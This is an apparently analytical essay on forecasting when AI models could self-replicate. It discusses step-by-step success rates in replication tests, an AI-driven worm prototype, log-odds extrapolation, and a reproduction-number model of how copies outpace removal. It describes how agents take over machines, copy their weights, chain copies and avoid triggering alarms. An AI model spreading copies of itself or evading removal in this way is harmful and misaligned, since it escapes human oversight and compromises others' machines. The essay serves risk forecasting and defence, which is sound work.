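The overall success rate is the product of the success rates at each step, so taking logarithms gives each step's share of an increase. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the overall rate rose by a factor of 4.97 (natural logarithm 1.60), and the rate at the final step rose by a factor of 3.70 (natural logarithm 1.31). The final step therefore accounts for about four fifths of the increase on a log scale.

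The Claude jump came from a large improvement at one bottleneck in each release, rather than small improvements in all eight skills. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the success rate for copying the weights rose from 23% to 86%, but the overall rate rose only from 6% to 16% because so few of the started copies answered. In the following release, the share that answered rose from 23% to 85%, and the overall rate increased sharply because no other bottleneck remained.

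The step counts would have given a much better warning than the overall success rate. Opus 4.5 got as far as starting the model in 26 of 37 runs (70%), compared with 4 of 36 for Opus 4. Someone with these counts could have predicted that fixing one remaining step would raise the success rate from 16% to as much as 70%, but not that the next model would fix it.

The GPT models got stuck at a different step. GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 runs but never started the model. GPT-5.1 started it once in 22 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 29, after which all 12 copies answered. Progress was also uneven. GPT-5.1 is newer than GPT-5 but copied the weights in 26% of its runs, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The overall success rate did not show this decline because it was zero for both models.

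### Intelligence, or time and memory?

Air and colleagues remark that many of the open-weight models' failures had little to do with the models' abilities. These models split the work between two agents, one to take over the machine and another to make the copy. When a run failed after the second agent had started, the usual cause was that a file transfer timed out or that the model filled its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The closed models, which the remark doesn't cover, did everything with one agent.

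Part of the rise among the Qwen models may reflect smaller file sizes rather than greater intelligence. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes. Those of the 27B model are considerably smaller, so they transfer faster. The smaller model copied its weights in all 27 runs that reached that step, while the larger one succeeded in 9 of 12. A faster network or a longer time limit could raise the success rate without any change in the model or its general capability scores. File size can't explain the Claude results, because all the closed models had to copy the same 119 gigabytes.

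Ability and circumstance overlap, though, because a capable agent can work around some limits. For example, it can check on a slow transfer without filling its context window with progress messages, which a weak agent may not think to do. Testers could measure how much the limits matter by running the same model with twice the time and a larger context window.

The handover between the two agents was another weak point. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 runs but started its second agent in only 15 of them. The 27B model gained full control slightly less often, in 28 runs (58% against 64%), but started its second agent in 27 of them. It also did better on the steps after the handover. Each model had its own harness and its own command for starting the second agent, so the test can't show how much of this advantage came from the model itself.

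### Copies of copies

A copy also has to be able to copy itself. To test this, Air and colleagues saved working copies made by Qwen3.5-122B and set them to attack a new target. This second hop succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%, interval 5 to 15%), compared with 19% for the first hop. The third hop succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs without a refusal (6%, interval 3 to 13%).

The copies gained full control of their targets in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64% on the first hop, perhaps because the targets were different. They did worse after that, mostly in starting the second agent and transferring the weights. On the third hop the model also refused in 327 of 421 runs, which Air and colleagues attribute to the target's name appearing in the prompt. With refusals counted, the third-hop success rate is 1.4%.

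If each copy had a single try, the chance of three successive copies would be the product of the three rates (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06), or about 0.1%. The chain through the United States, Finland and India used the stronger 27B model, but at 33% per hop, even that model would complete three hops only about 4% of the time. The chain shows that such a sequence is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often one would happen. A failed attempt matters less if each copy can attack many machines, and the reproduction number accounts for this.

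### A worm that keeps trying

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when copies get more than one try in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a prototype worm around an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU and released it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, summarises the worm's success rates as about 80% for finding a machine's weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for installing a copy. Multiplied together, these rates give a success rate of about 37% per attack.

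The paper's figures are close to this. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts and took over the machine in 44%. If the 44% refers to all attempts, as the wording suggests, it already accounts for failures to identify the weakness, and about 39% of attempts ended in a copy (0.44 × 0.88). Clark's 53% resembles two other figures in the paper, 52% and 55%, but those are averages over machines, so an easy machine counts as much as one that the worm attacked many times.

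The 88% depends on help from the harness. Without help, the model kept making errors when it set up software on a new machine, so Guan and colleagues gave it ready-made tools. Most of the copies also sent their questions to a shared pool of GPUs instead of running their own model. In a separate test, the worm started with full access to the target and had to install the model as well. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). If the worm is as likely to take over machines with GPUs as other machines, about 30% of attacks on them would produce a fully independent copy.

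Over a week, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, because other copies retried machines where earlier attempts had failed. This is well above 39%, but five independent tries per machine at that rate would have reached 92%. Some machines may have had fewer tries, and others were harder to infect. Guan and colleagues report that the spread slowed as mostly these harder machines remained. Conditions otherwise favoured the worm, since every machine had at least one known weakness and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, according to Guan and colleagues' project page.

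In 66% of failed takeovers, the model chose a suitable approach but wrote faulty code. This suggests that a single weak skill caused most of the failures, much as in the Claude results.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden jumps well before anyone measured replication this way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it, and collected dozens of examples. In a well-known one, retold in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

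In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring produced most of these jumps. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the probabilities multiply, as they do across the steps of a task. Accuracy is roughly the chance of getting one digit right raised to the power of the number of digits, though Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the digits are not really independent. When they gave partial credit for the same answers, performance rose smoothly. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, they found that the small models had low success rates that had previously looked like zero. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

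Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, and they found gradual improvement behind the apparent jumps in six of their examples. But they thought strict scoring was an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer from a list, so there was no chain of steps whose success rates would multiply.

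Later work has supported both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted performance against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain point, even under smooth scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though in small models. By contrast, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, with 1,186 models tested on six of them and 4,569 on six harder ones. The survey suggests the findings can be reconciled, because a single training run may either acquire an ability or miss it, while the chance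 of acquiring it rises smoothly with the size of the model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the scoring, the prompt and the selection of questions. The Claude jump has not been tested in all these ways, but it already looks much less sudden when the scoring gives partial credit. Averaged over all runs, including those that failed early, Opus 4 completed about 5.4 of the 8 milestones, Opus 4.5 about 6.7 and Opus 4.6 about 7.6.

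The jump still matters even if partial credit makes the scores rise more smoothly, because a copy that nearly starts can't do anything. The all-or-nothing success rate is therefore what matters for safety, and partial scores are useful because they start to rise before it does.

### Which quantities can be forecast

Individual step success rates are the best candidates for forecasting, provided that enough runs reach the step and the rate is not close to 0% or 100%. But Claude's success rates on two steps each rose by more than 60 percentage points in one release, so a forecaster should give wide ranges instead of extending a trend line.

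The overall success rate can be forecast from the step rates, but only for a stated harness, time limit and number of retries. The step rates also show how much success could rise if the weakest step stopped failing, but not when that will happen. For GPT-5.4, the weakest step was starting the copied model. It had copied the weights in 29 of 36 runs, so removing this obstacle could raise its success rate from 33% to as much as 81%.

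The first success is much harder to predict. It depends on how many runs the testers do, as with the LiveBench score of 39, and on when the model overcomes the last bottleneck. If a model fails at one step in every run, testers also can't tell whether it could complete the later steps. Qwen3.5-35B took over the target in nine runs but never found its own model files, so we don't know from this test whether it could have copied or started them. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, found the files in seven runs and produced four working copies.

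## Turning a rising success rate into a date

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that leading AI models' success rate on simplified replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Extending that rise would give an estimate of when models will succeed almost every time, but the estimate may be unreliable.

The figures come from 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, the institute's set of component tests. Some RepliBench tasks require a model to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. Each model normally got ten tries at each task. The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of tries, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60%. The institute warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". Calculating a date from the figures anyway shows how much the result depends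 on the forecaster's assumptions.

### From percentages to odds

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they can't go above 100. Forecasters often convert them to odds first. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, because it succeeds four times for each failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. For a success rate p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

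On this scale, 5% becomes −2.94, 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41, 90% becomes 2.20 and 99% becomes 4.60. Going from 90% to 99% takes more progress than going from 60% to 90%, which seems right if the last few failures are the hardest to remove. A straight line on this scale becomes an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted in percentages. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, plots models' hacking abilities over time on a similar scale, where a 400-point gain multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

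The institute's figures rise by 3.35 units of log-odds from early 2023 to summer 2025. That is about 2.4 years, so they rise by about 1.40 units a year. At this pace, the success rate would reach 90% about 15 months after summer 2025, around November 2026, and 99% after three years, in the summer of 2028. If "2023 to 2025" instead means exactly two years, the pace is about 1.67 units a year, and the success rate would reach 90% after roughly 13 months and 99% after 2.5 years. The calculations below use the longer period.

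The starting figure matters too, because "less than 5%" could mean 4% or 1%. That difference is small in percentage points but large in log-odds, so a model that starts at 1% must improve faster to reach 60% in the same time. Starting from 1% makes the forecast date for 90% five months earlier, at about June 2026. A success rate near zero is therefore a poor starting point for this kind of forecast unless the testers have done enough runs to measure it accurately.

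### Other curves through the same two points

Two points are enough to draw a line, but they can't show whether a line is the right shape. Three simple curves pass through both of the institute's figures and give quite different dates:

| Curve through 5% and 60% | Time from summer 2025 to 90% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log-odds | 15 months | 36 months |
| Straight line in percentages | 16 months | 20 months |
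| S-shaped curve, with one of the 11 tasks staying impossible | 32 months | never |

The first two curves reach 90% at almost the same time, but their dates for 99% are 16 months apart. The straight line in percentages can't hold for long, since it passes 100% after 21 months and implies a negative success rate for models from before the end of 2022. It may still describe the middle of the rise fairly well, because an S-shaped curve is nearly straight there.

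A score from a model released halfway through the period would help show which line fits better, because the log-odds line predicts a success rate of 22% at that point and the straight line in percentages predicts 33%. Individual models scatter around any trend, so one score would hardly be enough to choose between the lines, but a dozen might be. Even a dozen would provide little evidence about the top of the curve, where the impossible task makes the biggest difference.

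That third curve is more realistic than it may look, because the institute found that the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep their access. An average of 60% can hide such differences. Suppose a model succeeds at the four stages of replication 95%, 85%, 40% and 20% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if it has to complete all four in a row, and the stages are independent, it succeeds only about 6% of the time. So we can't take a forecast that the average will reach 90% to mean that models will replicate from start to finish in 90% of runs.

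We also don't know how well these 11 tasks represent replication in general. The institute calculates a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of success rates across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is 35 percentage points, a plausible figure for such a mixed set, the standard error is 35/√11, or about 11 points. A true rate of 71% in summer 2025 would put 90% success ten months away, while a true rate of 49% would put it 22 months away. One standard error in either direction therefore gives a 12-month range of dates, even if the assumed shape of the curve is right.

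Some errors have a known direction. For certain models from before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date. If the later versions were better, the older models look too capable for their age, and the true pace was faster than the plot shows. The institute also says it may underestimate the best that models can do, because it often couldn't train them further for the task and didn't always build a special harness. In late 2024, the best outside harnesses raised the average success rate on a test of fixing software by almost 40% over a basic harness. Raising replication success from 60% to 70% with a better harness would equal about four months of progress at the institute's rate.

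The rate of improvement depends on the test. In the Palisade experiments, the Claude models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, an increase of more than four units of log-odds and about three times the institute's yearly rate. A forecaster can't apply the rate from one test to another, even when both are meant to measure replication.

### Forecasting capability first

Developers don't improve models by the same amount every year. A two-stage forecast accounts for this by first predicting the general capability score of future models, then using the results of existing models to estimate how often a model with that score would replicate.

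Suppose the best general capability score, C, starts at C₀ and rises by g points a year, so that after t years

C = C₀ + g × t.

Suppose also that replication success follows a logistic curve, with half the runs succeeding at a score of D and a steepness of a. Then

log-odds of success = a × (C − D),

and the log-odds rise by a × g each year. An observed rise in success could come from a steep curve and slow general progress, or from a shallow curve and fast progress. The two explanations lead to different forecasts if general progress later changes speed.

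There is far more data on general capability than on replication. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so one release raised the record by as much as about four months of progress at the earlier pace.

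If the index had risen by 14 points a year throughout the institute's period, the steepness would be about 0.10 per point (1.40/14). Going from 60% to 90% success would then take 18 points, and going from 60% to 99% would take 42. If the best models in summer 2025 scored 150, as GPT-5 does at its medium setting, success on the institute's 11 tasks would reach 90% at a score of about 168. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have both passed that score.

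The institute could check this prediction by running the same tasks on both models. The prediction is sensitive to the steepness of the curve. If the steepness were 0.07 instead of 0.10, a model would need a score of about 176 to reach 90%, and neither model has scored that high. The steepness comes from the same two figures as before, so the calculation adds no evidence about the curve. To get that evidence, testers would have to run many models with different general capability scores through one replication test and fit the curve to all the results.

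With the two-stage method, a forecaster can use Epoch AI's score for each new model to check whether general progress is ahead of schedule, and adjust the date without waiting for another replication test. The adjustment will be misleading if the new model is unusually good or bad at replication for its score, as it might be after heavy training on command-line work.

### When progress speeds up

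General progress seems to have sped up, at least at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and attributes most of the speed-up to AI that helps with the research. Anthropic announced the same month that it had met its own policy threshold for accelerated research. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

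The table shows how faster progress would change the dates in the example above, still assuming a steepness of 0.10:

| Rise in the general capability score | From 60% to 90% success | From 60% to 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 15 months | 36 months |
| 28 points a year | 8 months | 18 months |
| 14 points a year at first, with the pace doubling each year | 11 months | 19 months |

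In all three cases, success reaches 90% at the same general capability score, and only the date differs. Faster progress would make a forecast of "90% success in November 2026" wrong, but not a forecast of "90% success at a score of 168". This is a good reason to publish the score along with the date.

METR's estimate doesn't show that Epoch AI's index will rise by 28 points a year. The estimate covers one company, while the index follows the best model from any company, and the two measure progress differently. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and the result is easy to check. A laboratory replication test is such a task, because testers can check whether the copy responds. Earning money or avoiding discovery on the open internet is much less well specified, so progress there may not have sped up as much.

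Acceleration could also lower the score at which models reach 90% success, if most of the gains are on software tasks and carry over to installing models on new machines. A forecaster would need replication results from recent models to notice this change.

### Anthropic's forecast for small models

Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, published the most explicit forecast on 12 October 2026. They projected that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's replication ability by the end of that year if these models kept improving at their historical rate.

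The model's size matters because security experts had regarded size as an obstacle to replication. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says that replicating a full language model is not like copying a small worm across a network. He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. His objection is much weaker for a model that can run on household devices.

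GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is not such a model. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), it has 744 billion parameters and scored 51 on the testing firm's Intelligence Index in June 2026, more than any other open-weight model at the time. A 30-billion-parameter model would have to match it at replication with a twenty-fifth as many parameters. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters at a time.

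Zhou and Freeman tested the parts of small-model replication in separate experiments. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes one in which Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on unfamiliar hardware. The devices included a Mac, a computer with a powerful graphics card and a Jetson Nano, a small circuit board for AI projects. Qwen had to read the error messages and install whatever was missing, and it succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware.

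Another experiment tested whether very cheap devices could run a larger model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the whole model, so it ran only a few layers. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of a word. The researchers divided the model up themselves, so the experiment tested the hardware and not an agent's ability to install itself.

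Artificial Analysis reports that GLM-5.2 writes about 43,000 tokens per task on its index. At the TV boxes' speed, a model that wrote as much would take about 31 hours per task. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect that a population of small replicators might take days to double.

### The test that small models have to match

Only the third experiment covered the whole copying cycle, and the level in the forecast comes from it. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each emulating an Android device. They placed a worm on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to each and start a working model there. GLM-5.2 directed the work, and the installed model was Llama 3.1 8B. After a successful installation, the worm continued from the new device.

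GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the remaining one. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Five trials are enough to show that GLM-5.2 can do the task but not how reliably it does. The 95% Wilson interval for its chance of reaching all eight devices runs from 38% to 96%. A forecast that small models will "match" GLM-5.2 therefore needs a target success rate and a number of trials that would count as proof.

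The test left out some of the hardest work. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the devices had an open port that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. Zhou and Freeman say this makes the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. The copies depended on that server to direct them, so switching it off would have stopped the worm.

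This is why the forecast is about small models catching up. At present, the only model that can manage the copying is too large to run on the devices. If a model small enough to run on them could manage it, the worm would no longer need a server. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) quotes Zhou and Freeman's own statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

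Even a 30-billion-parameter model is large for a household device. Saxton tested a 1-billion-parameter model on a computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as one of the TV boxes. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices in his house that it could control. It followed the rules but switched on a garage light that was not on the list. This was only one evening with one model, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates the gap between what fits comfortably on a single cheap device and what the forecast describes. A 26-billion-parameter replicator would have to capture a group of such devices, divide itself among them and keep them working together.

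### How firm is "the end of this year"?

According to Nolan, Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved, then calculated when such models would reach GLM-5.2's level if they kept improving at that rate. They call the resulting date a rough estimate.

The forecast has the advantage of looking only eleven weeks ahead. If small models improved a quarter more slowly than expected, the gap would take about fifteen weeks to close instead of eleven, and the date would slip to late January 2027. The choice between a straight line and an S-shaped curve also matters less over a few weeks than over several years.

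The definition of "match" adds more uncertainty. A small model could equal GLM-5.2 on a set of benchmark questions and still fail the copying test. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute found that open models caught up with closed ones after about four months on the Artificial Analysis index, but after as much as eight months on METR's tests of longer tasks. The institute suggests that developers of open models may concentrate on popular benchmarks, or that their models may struggle more with long agent tasks. Either explanation would probably apply to small models too, so a small model that equals GLM-5.2 on general benchmarks in December might not equal it at replication until the spring.

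GLM-5.2 is a partial test of forecasts made from such gaps. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was available by mid-June, about four months later. A forecaster who added the institute's gap of four to eight months to Opus 4.6's release date would have predicted an open-weight model of that level between June and October. That would have been right, but only for hacking ability, and one correct prediction could be luck.

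Changes to the harness could bring small-model replication forward without a new model. In another of Zhou and Freeman's experiments, Qwen3.5-9B left notes about its failed attempts for later copies to use. With the same weights throughout, its success rate at setting up a model was 45% in the first generation and between 61% and 84% in later ones. On the log-odds scale, this gain equals between six and sixteen months of progress at the rate in the institute's report. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a forecast based on new models alone could put the date a year too late.

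华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers also let the 9-billion-parameter model query Claude Opus 4.8 for advice. This did not improve its results, because the small model could not formulate useful questions when it ran into a complicated fault.

In a different test, run by Palisade, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model has already copied itself, succeeding in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse. The prepared target machines probably made this task easier than installing software on an imitation Android device. Someone who asked in the autumn of 2026 when a model below 30 billion parameters would first replicate could therefore have concluded from Palisade's results that one already had, or from Anthropic's that one would within months.

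The forecast will be easy to check if Zhou and Freeman repeat their eight-device test with the small models released by the end of December. Twenty trials per model would be better than five. A high score on a general benchmark would be much weaker confirmation, since the forecast is interesting only if it holds for the copying itself.

### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of Rocky Linux and chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, that they ran only because the researchers' software started them, and that the target machines were unprotected. Kurtzer thinks the experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at *The Register*, raised similar objections,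 according to The Dispute Index.

Kurtzer is right that an agent that enters an unprotected system has not hacked it, and because the server was separate, GLM-5.2 did not strictly copy itself. These are good reasons not to treat the 4-out-of-5 result as an estimate of success on real devices, and Zhou and Freeman largely accept this when they call it an upper bound. The explicit instructions are not a good reason to discount the result, because a test of ability has to tell the model what to do.

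None of this shows that the date is wrong. Small models may well match GLM-5.2 on an easy test by the end of the year, and a harder test would have a later date. Kurtzer's objections are more about the event's importance than its timing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

The disagreement would be easier to resolve if the forecast covered several versions of the test. Researchers could close the open port, or require the model that directs the copying to run on the devices it has taken over. Each version would have its own success rates and date, and the later dates for the harder versions would show how much the present result depends on the help the agent received.

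### How well forecasters have done

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

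Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but his own forecast was still far too low. He predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. He was wrong by 3.5 units on the log-odds scale, slightly more than the entire rise in replication success that the UK AI Security Institute measured between early 2023 and summer 2025.

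At the institute's rate of 1.40 units a year, an error of that size would make a forecast date for replication wrong by two and a half years. There may be no surprise in replication like the one in mathematics, but replication depends on some of the same improvements in training, and the Claude models improved by a similar amount in Palisade's test.

The record is a reason to leave more room for early dates than for late ones, but it doesn't provide a fixed correction. Some of the forecasts Todd scored were about company revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Demand for AI products is weak evidence of how quickly a small model will learn to install itself on a television box. It is also unclear which of Todd's groups Zhou and Freeman resemble. As AI experts, they might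 be expected to predict too late a date, but they work for a company, and company leaders tended to predict dates that were a little too early.

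## When copies would outpace removal

Copies of an AI outpace removal when the reproduction number, R, is above 1. A replication test measures how often an attempt succeeds, but R also depends on how often a copy tries, how many of its attempts reach a usable machine and how long it survives.

### What R consists of

The simplest formula multiplies four quantities:

R = a × m × s × T,

where a is the number of attempts a copy makes per day, m is the share of attempts that reach a suitable machine, s is the success rate on suitable machines, and T is the average number of days a copy survives. The first three give the number of new copies per day, and T says for how many days they keep coming.

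A machine is suitable if the copy can reach it, it has the hardware to run the copy, and it doesn't already host one. It also has to resemble the machines on which testers measured s. Palisade's targets all had a planted weakness, so an estimate of R that uses Palisade's success rates will be too high if it counts machines without a comparable weakness as suitable.

Suppose a copy makes 24 attempts a day and survives for ten days, which is 240 attempts in its lifetime. If every attempt reaches a suitable machine, R exceeds 1 as soon as more than one attempt in 240 succeeds, a success rate of about 0.4%. If only one attempt in twenty reaches a suitable machine, the copy has 12 useful tries and needs a success rate above 8.3%. The table shows the success rate at which R equals 1 for other values, still with 24 attempts a day:

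| Average survival | Every attempt reaches a suitable machine | One in 20 does | One in 200 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.14% | 2.8% | 28% |
| 10 days | 0.4% | 8.3% | 83% |
| 1 day | 4.2% | 83% | impossible |
| 6 hours | 17% | impossible | impossible |

In the cases marked "impossible" in the table, a copy reaches fewer than one suitable machine in its lifetime, so the population would die out even if the agent never failed.

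The required capability therefore depends on the supply of machines and the speed of removal, so no fixed capability score marks the spread threshold. A twentyfold change in the supply of machines could move the threshold by about 31 points on Epoch AI's index, or more than two years of progress at 14 points a year. This estimate takes the gap between 0.4% and 8.3%, which is about 3.1 units on the log-odds scale, and divides it by the steepness of 0.10 per point estimated earlier from the UK AI Security Institute's figures.

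Success rates in some laboratory tests are already above most of the figures in the table. At the 33% that Palisade measured for its best open-weight model, R passes 1 once a copy reaches three suitable machines before removal, compared with one machine for a model that never failed. Raising the success rate further can therefore at most triple R, while m and T could easily vary by factors of a hundred.

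A more capable agent would probably also find suitable machines faster and stay hidden longer, so better models may raise R by more than their success rates suggest. But the replication tests described so far don't measure those effects. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents while the weights stay in place. It treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment, because a benchmark score can't supply it.

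### Growth and extinction

A population can die out by chance even when R is above 1, because the first copy may disappear before it has made another. The simplest birth-and-death model gives the probability. It assumes that every copy has the same constant chance per day of copying itself and the same constant chance of disappearing. The next thing to happen to a copy is then replication, with probability R/(1 + R), or removal, with probability 1/(1 + R). After a replication there are two lines of descent, and both have to end for the population to die out. If q is the probability that a line started by one copy eventually ends,

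q = 1/(1 + R) + [R/(1 + R)] × q².

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the second applies when R is above 1. At R = 2, half of all releases die out. In the rest, the number of copies doubles about every T × ln 2 / (R − 1) days, which is about seven days if copies survive for ten days on average.

Just above the threshold, most releases fail. At R = 1.2, a line started by one copy dies out 83% of the time, but if ten copies are released separately, there is an 84% chance that at least one line survives. A few failed releases would therefore be poor evidence that R was below 1.

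Real spread may be more uneven than the model assumes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes 12 experimental runs in which AI agents infected one another through material they shared. Of the 318 infected agents, 53% never infected another, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. That is only slightly more uneven than the simple model predicts at R = 1, where 50% of copies leave no successor and the top 20% produce about 65% of new ones.

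Copies of a model might differ much more in how many new copies they make, since a server in a data centre can do far more than a television. If a tiny minority of copies did nearly all the spreading, a line of copies would be more likely to die out early. The dispersion parameter measures this unevenness, with lower values meaning more uneven spread. If it fell from the simple model's value of 1 to 0.1 while R stayed at 2, the chance of extinction would rise from 50% to about 89%. Defenders could also greatly reduce R by concentrating on the machines that spread the most copies.

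The formula also treats survival as independent of what the copy does, although every attempt risks setting off an alarm. Suppose removal comes only through such alarms, and each attempt has a probability d of causing one. A copy then makes 1/d attempts on average before removal, whether it makes them in an hour or a month, and

R = m × s / d.

The population grows if an attempt is more likely to produce a copy than to get the attacker caught. Working faster speeds up growth but doesn't raise R. Many tests of hacking ability provide little information about d. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts.

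### A limited supply of machines

Growth also slows as copies use up the available machines. If a share x of the suitable machines already host a copy, R falls from its initial value, R₀, to R₀ × (1 − x), and the population stops growing when x reaches 1 − 1/R₀. A worm with an R₀ of 2 would level off at half of the machines, and one with an R₀ of 10 at 90%. This assumes that a copy can return to a machine after its owner has removed the previous one. If owners fix the weakness when they remove a copy, fewer suitable machines remain and the outbreak eventually ends. With an R₀ of 2, it would reach about 80% of the machines before ending.

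*AgentWorm* (2026) applies the version with reinfection to malicious instructions that pass between AI agents. It combines measured success rates with an assumption that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. It projects that even if operators detected and cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, 37% to 58% of agents would remain infected at any time, depending on the model. These projections also depend on how the paper counts, because it uses the name R₀ for two quantities. One is contacts times success rate and runs from about 2 to 4. The other, the only one that corresponds to R as defined here, also accounts for removal and runs from 21 to 32 when operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle.

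The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 shows how quickly software can exhaust a supply of vulnerable machines. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, a pace at which a single copy would have reached 75,000 machines in under two and a half minutes. Slammer did infect about that many, but it took around ten minutes to reach most of them because its own traffic clogged parts of the network and fewer vulnerable machines remained. Removal hardly affected the outcome because the spread was nearly over before anyone could respond.

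The 119 gigabytes of weights in Palisade's test are roughly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm, which was 376 bytes long. Sending them takes at least 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed, so copies of this size can't double every few seconds. Defenders would have hours or days to respond, but R can be high even when growth is slow. If copies survive for months, a population that doubles once a week is well above the threshold.

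### Copies that work together

The threshold so far is for copies that work alone. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask what happens if copies cooperate, starting from the same threshold in a different form. If a share μ of the population disappears during the time one attempt takes, and each success adds κ copies, isolated agents need a success rate of at least μ/κ to keep the population from shrinking. With hourly attempts, ten days' survival and one copy per success, that is 1/240, the same 0.4% as before.

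They then assume that agents share their discoveries, so that the chance of success rises with the number of agents, N:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β).

Here p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much cooperation helps. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, and the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. With β = 0.035, a population below about 463 agents shrinks and a larger one grows, even though every agent is the same model. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the biologist Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

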